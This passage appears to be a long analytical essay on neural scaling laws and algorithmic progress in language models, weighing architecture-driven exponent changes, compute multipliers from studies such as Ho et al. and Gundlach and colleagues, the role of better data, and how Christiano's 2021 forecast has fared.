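If two architectures follow power laws with the same exponent and approach the same irreducible loss, their curves never cross. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale, so at least some of the curves were not parallel over the range tested. The exponents may differ, but the gain from an architecture could also vary with scale for another reason, or the training settings could have suited some architectures only at certain sizes.

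Networks that predict the forces on atoms provide a clearer case. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount. An equivariant network has this rule built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. Wang, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that building in the right symmetry changes the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

The geometric theory suggests why this could happen. Rotations in space account for three of the independent ways in which the data vary, and an equivariant network doesn't have to cover them. If d is 12 for an ordinary network, it is 9 for an equivariant one, and 4/d rises from 0.33 to 0.44. The result shows that an architecture can improve the exponent, but it doesn't make such a change likely for language models, because text has few symmetries as exact as rotation.

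*Smelt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sparse mixture-of-experts language models, one that runs its middle layers twice and one that runs them once. The looped model has the steeper compute curve, but the models also differ in width, number of experts and attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

### Growing a transformer during training

Chen and colleagues, from New York University and the company Q Labs, changed one thing at a time. Their changes address two ways a deep transformer may waste computation.

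Each block of a transformer adds its output, a vector, to a running total. The total grows with depth, so each new output changes it proportionally less. If every output has length 1 and the outputs are uncorrelated, the total has length 4 after 16 blocks, and the next output is a quarter as long. After 64 blocks the total has length 8, and the next output is only an eighth as long. Late blocks in a deep model may therefore do very little, a problem known as the curse of depth.

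Chen and colleagues divided the transformer into an opening part, a core and a closing part, and placed a "boundary operator" between them. The operator rescales the list to a standard size and adds back the output of the opening part. This gives later blocks more influence, takes almost no extra computation and adds no parameters.

Their other change is to add depth during training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so some layers may contribute little early on. Chen and colleagues started with two passes through the core and switched to four somewhere between half and four fifths of the way through training. In one version, the new passes begin as copies of the trained core and diverge from it as training continues. In the other, all passes share the same parameters, and the model stores no more parameters than a standard transformer.

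They worked out separate settings for each architecture, including the number of tokens per parameter, which ranged from 5 for the standard transformer to 8 for one of the grown models. They then trained a series of models of increasing size for each architecture, using up to about 10^20 operations. The table shows the compute multipliers over the standard transformer.

| Change | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
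|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two core passes with separate parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Growing to four passes with shared parameters | 1.12 | 1.36 |

The 1.12 in the last row follows from the reported ratio between the two grown versions. Adding layers gives a constant shift, while the boundary operator and growth each give a multiplier that increases with compute. The increase doesn't depend on the assumed irreducible loss, because Chen and colleagues found the multipliers by interpolating between measured losses.

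Two further results support their explanation that the growing multiplier comes from the use of depth. When they increased only the width of the models, the boundary operator gave a constant gain. They also estimated the layer at which a model has nearly settled on its prediction. At 10^20 operations, this was layer 20 for a deep transformer without the operator and layer 24 for an equally deep one with it.

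The fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168, or 4.9% higher, for the version that grows with separate parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found a 4.5% difference between their retro and modern transformers. One group calls a gap of this size an exponent improvement, and the other treats it as practically no change. If the gap Gundlach and colleagues found is real, the modern transformer's lead would grow from about 1.3 at 10^15 operations to almost 4 by 10^25.

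Both groups report fitting errors of 0.001 or less, but poor settings can cause larger errors. When Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, their looped and grown models gained more on the standard transformer than with properly scaled learning rates. The ladders all used the Muon optimizer, whose advantage over Adam shrank in this study as the models grew deeper. Part of the operator's growing gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that Muon has with depth. The batch size was about half a million tokens throughout, so the smallest standard model had only about 1,100 updates, which could change the slope of the standard transformer's curve.

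### The held-out run and the comparison with GPT-3

To test the fit, Chen and colleagues trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23 × 10^21 operations. They trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages on which they had already repeated the ladders for the grown and standard transformers. The model's loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They calculated a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 at 10^25 operations from the two fitted curves.

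The run shows that the grown model kept improving about as expected, but it tests only one of the two curves behind the multiplier, because it didn't include a standard transformer trained at the same budget. The grown model's loss was also 0.03 lower than predicted, which is not a small difference. If the reducible loss at that point is about 1.0, it is equivalent to a factor of 1.3 in compute. The true multiplier is then about 2.3 if the standard transformer would have landed exactly on its curve, and about 1.8 if it would also have come in 0.03 lower.

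According to the abstract, the 7.4-billion-parameter model also matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with roughly 20 times less compute. On CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, the new model scored 0.3865 and GPT-3 scored an estimated 0.3852. The new model used 1.23 × 10^21 operations, and GPT-3 used about 19 times as many, 2.31 × 10^22.

Most of that ratio comes from better text, a better optimizer and other refinements since 2020, rather than from growth or the boundary operator. On the CORE tasks, Chen and colleagues project that their standard transformer would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the grown model to match the various versions of GPT-3. It would therefore match the 13-billion-parameter version with roughly one-fifth to one-eighth of the compute that version used. Switching from general web text to FineWeb-Edu alone accounted for a factor of about 1.5 on these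 tasks. The GPT-3 score also comes from a separate evaluation, and Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative rather than controlled.

### What a slightly better exponent is worth

An exponent improvement beats any constant shift if compute grows far enough, but "far enough" can be out of reach. On FineWeb-Edu, the exponents are 0.1095 for the standard transformer and 0.1146 for the grown one. If C is the grown model's compute, the multiplier grows as

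C^(0.1146/0.1095 − 1) = C^0.0466

so it takes nearly three million times as much compute to double it. Extending the projection from 2.7 at 10^25 operations gives these values:

| Multiplier | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| 2.7 | 10^25 |
| 4 | About 5 × 10^28 |
| 10 | About 10^37 |

A multiplier of 10 would require about 1.6 trillion times the compute of a 10^25-operation run. Even if training budgets for notable models kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, reaching this scale from 10^25 would take about 20 years. The estimate is very sensitive to the exponents. Widening the gap between them by 0.001 would lower the compute needed to about 10^35 operations, and narrowing it by 0.001 would raise it to about 10^40.

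By contrast, an architecture with a constant multiplier of 4 would be the better choice for every budget up to 5 × 10^28 operations. Even a constant gain of 1.4, which Qiu and colleagues reported for Muon, exceeds the gain from the boundary operator alone until about 10^22 operations. Judging a change that affects the exponent therefore requires knowing the size of the effect and the multiplier at the starting point. The gain from the LSTM to the transformer appears so large at high compute because the exponent gap between them is several times wider.

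### Whether the theory and the new experiments can both be right

Liu and Gore predict that looped transformers and mixture-of-experts models change only the coefficients, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. The results on looping partly support this, since sharing parameters between passes raises the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, even in the grown models, where the increase is about 15%.

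The boundary operator is different because it may alter the mechanism behind the 1/ℓ term. Liu and Gore derive that term from layers that all do similar work, and the operator is meant to make late layers contribute more. If it moved a transformer into the other regime, the loss from limited depth would fall as 1/ℓ³ and the best width would grow as ℓ³. The loss from limited size would then fall as N^(−3/7), and the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 3/16, or 0.1875. This would fit the theory, which allows other classes of networks to have other exponents.

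The gain might also grow for a while and then stop. Chen and colleagues keep the width at 128 times the nominal number of layers at every size. With Liu and Gore's coefficients for Chinchilla, width and depth contribute equally to the loss at this ratio. If the operator removed all the loss from limited depth, it would therefore halve the loss from limited size. At the best split between parameters and text, the reducible loss would fall by a factor of √2, the same reduction as using (√2)^6 = 8 times as much compute. The compute multiplier could therefore rise towards 8 with scale while the final exponent remained 1/6.

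The efficiency gain from growth during training probably has a much lower limit. In the 7.4-billion-parameter model, each token passes through 35 blocks before the switch and 53 after it. If the switch comes 70% of the way through training, a model with all 53 blocks from the start would take about 1.3 times as much compute on the same text. It should reach at least as low a loss, unless starting shallow itself improves training. Since Chen and colleagues found four fixed passes to be less efficient than two, the gain from growth on this schedule can't be much more than 1.3 times over a model with two fixed passes. The measured gain rose from 1.09 at 10^18 operations to 1.16 at 10^20, so it may already be about halfway to that limit.

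The theory and the experiments are therefore compatible, either because the boundary operator changes how the loss depends on depth or because the gains will level off at larger scales. These two explanations would be hard to tell apart. If the multiplier stopped at 1.8 instead of rising to 2.7 at 10^25 operations, the grown model's reducible loss would be about 5% higher than projected. If its reducible loss is 1.0 at the budget of the held-out run, the difference at 10^25 would be less than 0.02, about as much as Kaplan and colleagues found between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

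## The gains set against a decade of algorithmic progress

The fourth test compares a gain with what the field usually achieves in the same time. This requires an estimate of how much more efficient training has become overall. In the most widely cited estimate, Ho et al. calculated that better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023. Later papers often attach this total to 2012–2023, the years Ho et al.'s data cover.

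### How Ho et al. arrived at 22,000

Ho et al. gathered test results on three standard collections of text and could use about 230 models. They began with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts loss from parameters N and training tokens D, and let both count for more the later a model appeared:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the start)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years since the start)

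The fit finds the values of a and b that best explain why newer models have lower losses than expected from their size and training text alone. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each parameter becomes 1.2 times as effective every year and each token 2.5 times as effective, reaching a given loss takes a third of the compute a year later.

Ho et al. tried about 90 variants of the formula and tested how well each predicted results held out from the fit. In the preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. People usually round this to a threefold gain per year, which compounds to a factor of about 20,000 over nine years. At exactly 8.4 months, the factor would be only 7,400, so the total depends heavily on small differences in the rate. Ho et al. also point out that their data contain no example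 of even a 10,000-fold saving.

Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and Ho et al. credit that growth with most of the improvement in language models. For example, they attribute 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to a larger model and 21% to better algorithms.

Their multiplier of 7.2 for the transformer equals nearly two years of progress at their rate. The two-year figure is more reliable than the multiplier, which depends on the compute exponent. In their fit, the transformer lowers the loss by only 4.6%, which converts to a factor of 7.2 with an exponent of about 0.024. With the exponent of 0.048 that describes the GPT-3 models, the same reduction converts to a factor of 2.7. Whitfill's critique gives a reason to suspect that their exponents are too low. But low exponents inflate the yearly rate in the same way. Doubling them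 lowers the yearly gain from threefold to 1.7-fold, and at that rate a factor of 2.7 still takes a little under two years.

Ho et al. also cite an earlier result by Hernandez and Brown, in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That result is probably the source of the factor of 60 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho et al.

Ho et al. fitted separate rates of progress before and after several cutoff years and found no clear slowdown after 2018. If the transformer had been a single jump, progress should have slowed once everyone had adopted it. A gain that keeps growing with compute would explain the lack of a slowdown, because each increase in compute would look like further algorithmic improvement. Their data can't confirm this explanation, since variants of the formula with changing exponents fitted about as well as the preferred one.

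### What single components contribute

Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the gains from individual innovations and checked whether they add up to the total. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Alternative | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function inside the feed-forward network | GeLU | 1.17 |
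| Rotary encoding, which tells attention where each token stands | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Every multiplier is below 2. Those for the components that separate the modern transformer from the retro version multiply to 3.55, but changing those components together gave a gain of only 1.33. This gap accounts for nearly all of the shortfall in the longer comparison with the LSTM, where multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures.

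Such a shortfall can arise when one component works only with another. Suppose that A alone gives a 1.5-fold gain and B adds a further factor of 1.2, but only if A is present. Together they give a 1.8-fold gain. Removing A from the finished model loses the full factor of 1.8, because B stops helping too, and removing B loses a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the two losses gives 2.16, which overstates the combined gain. Adding each component separately to the old model would give the opposite error, since B would appear useless.

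The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted across model sizes. Using individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7 for the refinements and 5.9 for the whole gain over the LSTM. With those figures, the gain predicted from the parts would be about 7.8, not much above the measured 5.9. The step from the LSTM to the retro transformer would then be worth only about 2.2 at this small scale, less than the refinements that followed it.

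### Rebuilding the total at 2023 budgets

At about 10^15 operations, the tested gains come to a factor of 7.9. Multiplying by estimates from the literature (2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for tokenizers) gives about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues close most of this gap by extrapolating to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which gives 3,360. They leave data and tokenizers out of that figure as too uncertain.

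They divide such a total among its causes on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that change A saves a factor of 8 and change B a factor of 2, so that a task that took 16 units of compute now takes 1. A removed 14 of the 15 units saved if it came first, but only 7 if it came second. A logarithmic scale counts doublings instead, so the order does not matter. A factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 2 is one, so A's share is 75% either way.

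| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The 72% depends partly on which gains one credits to the transformer. Chinchilla's rule corrected a mistake in how developers trained transformers, so one could credit its gain to the transformer too. The transformer's share would then be 88%.

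The shares are less sensitive than the total to the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that gap 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The share due to the switch from the LSTM would range only from about 64% to 78%.

At 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the old rule that computer chips double in capacity every two years, which gives a 32-fold increase in a decade. Better chips may therefore have helped someone training very small models more than better algorithms did.

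They describe the remaining difference from Ho et al. as a factor of 6.5, but the two totals cover different periods. They quote a rate of 2.83 times per year for Ho et al., which would compound to about 93,000 times over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 and make the difference a factor of 28. The smaller figure is fair for the years from 2014, since the reconstruction counts no gains before 2017. Data, tokenizers and many small innovations could explain either difference, as could an error in the LSTM's exponent.

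### One series of models, several rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year while the design stays the same. The multiplier rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers, giving a rate of 0%.

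If the first model in the series had a multiplier of 100 over an LSTM, the next three would have 163, 266 and 433. The multiplier would rise without any new invention in those years, only because the LSTM would need more and more additional compute to match each successive model.

The 0% rate holds if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. If the gain grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues measured, the rate against dense transformers is about 15% a year. Chinchilla's advantage over a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule rises from a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 operations to 18 at 10^24, or about 67% a year at the same yearly growth in compute. But it falls between 10^16 and 10^19 operations.

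A rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't predict how much next year's models will improve on this year's at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues stress that researchers could keep measuring rapid progress against LSTMs indefinitely, even if no one had a new idea.

### Rare jumps, small steps or better data

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare architectural jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, and that the jumps deliver their full gains only with more compute. The largest developers have therefore gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. If chips, energy or regulation limited compute, most of the measured algorithmic progress might stop as well. Important changes would also be harder to discover, because they may look modest in small-scale tests.

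Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely accepts this picture in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. His rough guesses are a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for everything they missed. He treats four other kinds of progress separately: methods for handling longer texts, adjustments to particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as reasoning training, that efficiency doesn't capture well.

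Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of language tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of about 600. He suggests splitting this into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for hardware-specific adjustments and 8 for better data. Because he chose these guesses to multiply to 600, they show that his account is possible but don't test it. Byrnes says he is no expert on the subject, and he takes his case for scale dependence from Gundlach and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

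Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) works out what the same findings would mean for forecasts. Using the first version of the experiment, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the historical path of compute from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer.

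This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. If runs were capped at 10^24 operations and algorithms improved threefold a year, developers could after five years match what took 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start. With Byrnes's 30% a year, they could match only what took 3.7 × 10^24. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research on algorithms. If budgets keep growing, however, restricting that research is unlikely to work, because larger experiments make scale-dependent gains easier to notice.

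Forethought has doubts about projecting this into the future. Larger budgets may open up new kinds of improvement, which would make the modest past gains at fixed compute a poor guide. It is also unclear whether post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress, depends on scale in the same way.

A different explanation is that most of the gain came from better training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that people mislead themselves by calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Patel and Han (2026) tested this explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the fully open OLMo-2, and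 the text ranged from pages that Reddit users had recommended to a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

On ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute over six years (1.51 a year), and newer recipes a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). Changing both together was worth a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year), well below the 44 that comes from multiplying the two. As with the components of the transformer, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total. Patel and Han regard the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores need not multiply when converted into compute.

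The experiment provides little evidence about the transformer or mixture-of-experts, because its earliest recipe was already a transformer and it compared only dense models. It also covers only small models, which Patel and Han think benefit more from careful filtering. Large models can absorb lower-quality text, and strict filtering can leave them with too little data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other, though the researchers who ran it claimed a factor of 10 for their own new collection. Patel and Han add that model research may have mattered most by making very large training runs possible, which a compute multiplier measured at small scale would not capture.

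Data and scale-dependent architecture probably both contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent architecture does. But better data can't explain the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues measured that gain on identical text.

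### Estimates of yearly progress

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer or Chinchilla | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, 2019 to 2025, small models | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction against an LSTM, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho et al. | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 |
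| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including after the main run | 10 (2 to 50) |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The highest includes better data, reasoning training and other improvements made after the main training run, while the lowest leaves out most of these. Measuring benchmark scores instead of loss also tends to raise the estimated rate, because developers can choose training text that resembles the benchmark.

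Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises the apparent rate further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model using about 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

The other reason is a shortage of suitable data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure further progress. Tracking which models reach a given score with the least training compute may leave only a few points for fitting a trend. GPT-5, for example, appeared about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly gain over a year implies a 5^12-fold gain, or about 244 million. Even within one study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,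 different methods gave central estimates of 6, 10 and 20.

Epoch AI doubts that architecture could account for anything close to its own best guess of the rate of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

The threefold rate is poorly suited to the fourth test because it already includes the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Comparing the transformer with it would partly compare the gain with itself. Patel and Han's rate avoids this problem because it excludes both the switch from LSTMs and the switch to mixture-of-experts. The table shows how many years of progress each gain would equal.

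| Gain | At 3 a year | At 1.57 a year | At 1.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Transformer, 77 (extrapolated to the 2017 budget) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 17 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 7 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The transformer's gain came with one new design, and even its lowest estimate in the table is more than the field would normally gain in a year. Mixture-of-experts took about eight years to reach a factor of 7. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the field would have gained a factor of 8 in that time, so the mixture-of-experts gain was ordinary progress.

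### Scoring Christiano's forecast

In September 2021, Christiano said that in a few years even a clever innovation worth a factor of four in compute would be very surprising. Among architectural changes, the newer mixture-of-experts designs challenge this view most clearly. Forethought cites 7-fold and 20-fold gains for them, and the 7-fold gain, from Tian and colleagues, is credible and larger than a factor of four.

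Both figures, however, are gains over a dense transformer, and mixture-of-experts was already in use when Christiano made his forecast. In early 2022, Clark and colleagues measured a gain of about 3 times at 7.8 × 10^20 operations. The formula of Tian and colleagues gives about 5.4 times at that budget, so the improvement since then is less than twofold, and many teams contributed to it.

Other recent architectures fall short of a factor of four. The calculation from the xLSTM results gives about 2. Chen and colleagues measured 1.55 for their grown transformer at 10^20 operations and projected 2.7 at 10^25. No single architectural idea since 2021 has clearly beaten the forecast in published measurements, though a less well-known change may have done better, and one that looks modest today could pass four at larger compute budgets.

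The forecast covered more than architecture, and it did less well when read that broadly. Chinchilla's rule, published in March 2022, gave about a fourfold gain at the scale of DeepMind's Gopher model and more at larger budgets. It came only six months after the forecast, which concerned a period a few years away. It also took more than 400 training runs to establish, so it is a poor fit for Christiano's idea of a gain from little work.

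Reasoning training is harder to dismiss. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, three years after the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics questions. Developers further train an existing transformer on problems with checkable answers, reinforcing the chains of reasoning that lead to correct ones. The network's layers and attention can stay the same, so this is not a change of architecture.

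The factor of 10 also measures something different from the multipliers for the transformer and mixture-of-experts. It comes from test scores, and a reasoning model writes many more tokens before it answers, so part of the compute saved in training is used later to run the model. But if Christiano's "clever innovation" includes training methods, the factor of 10 is the best evidence that his forecast was wrong.

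The published record may also be incomplete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds such multipliers, mostly around 1.2, sometimes around 2, and occasionally around 10. Byrnes doubts that these add up to the fourfold yearly gain Amodei estimates, and suspects that some count hardware improvements twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see utilization fall from 60% to 40%, and then record a 1.5-fold gain for restoring it to 60%, even though each chip does no more than before the purchase. Amodei named no example of a tenfold gain, so outsiders can't tell whether any came from an architecture.
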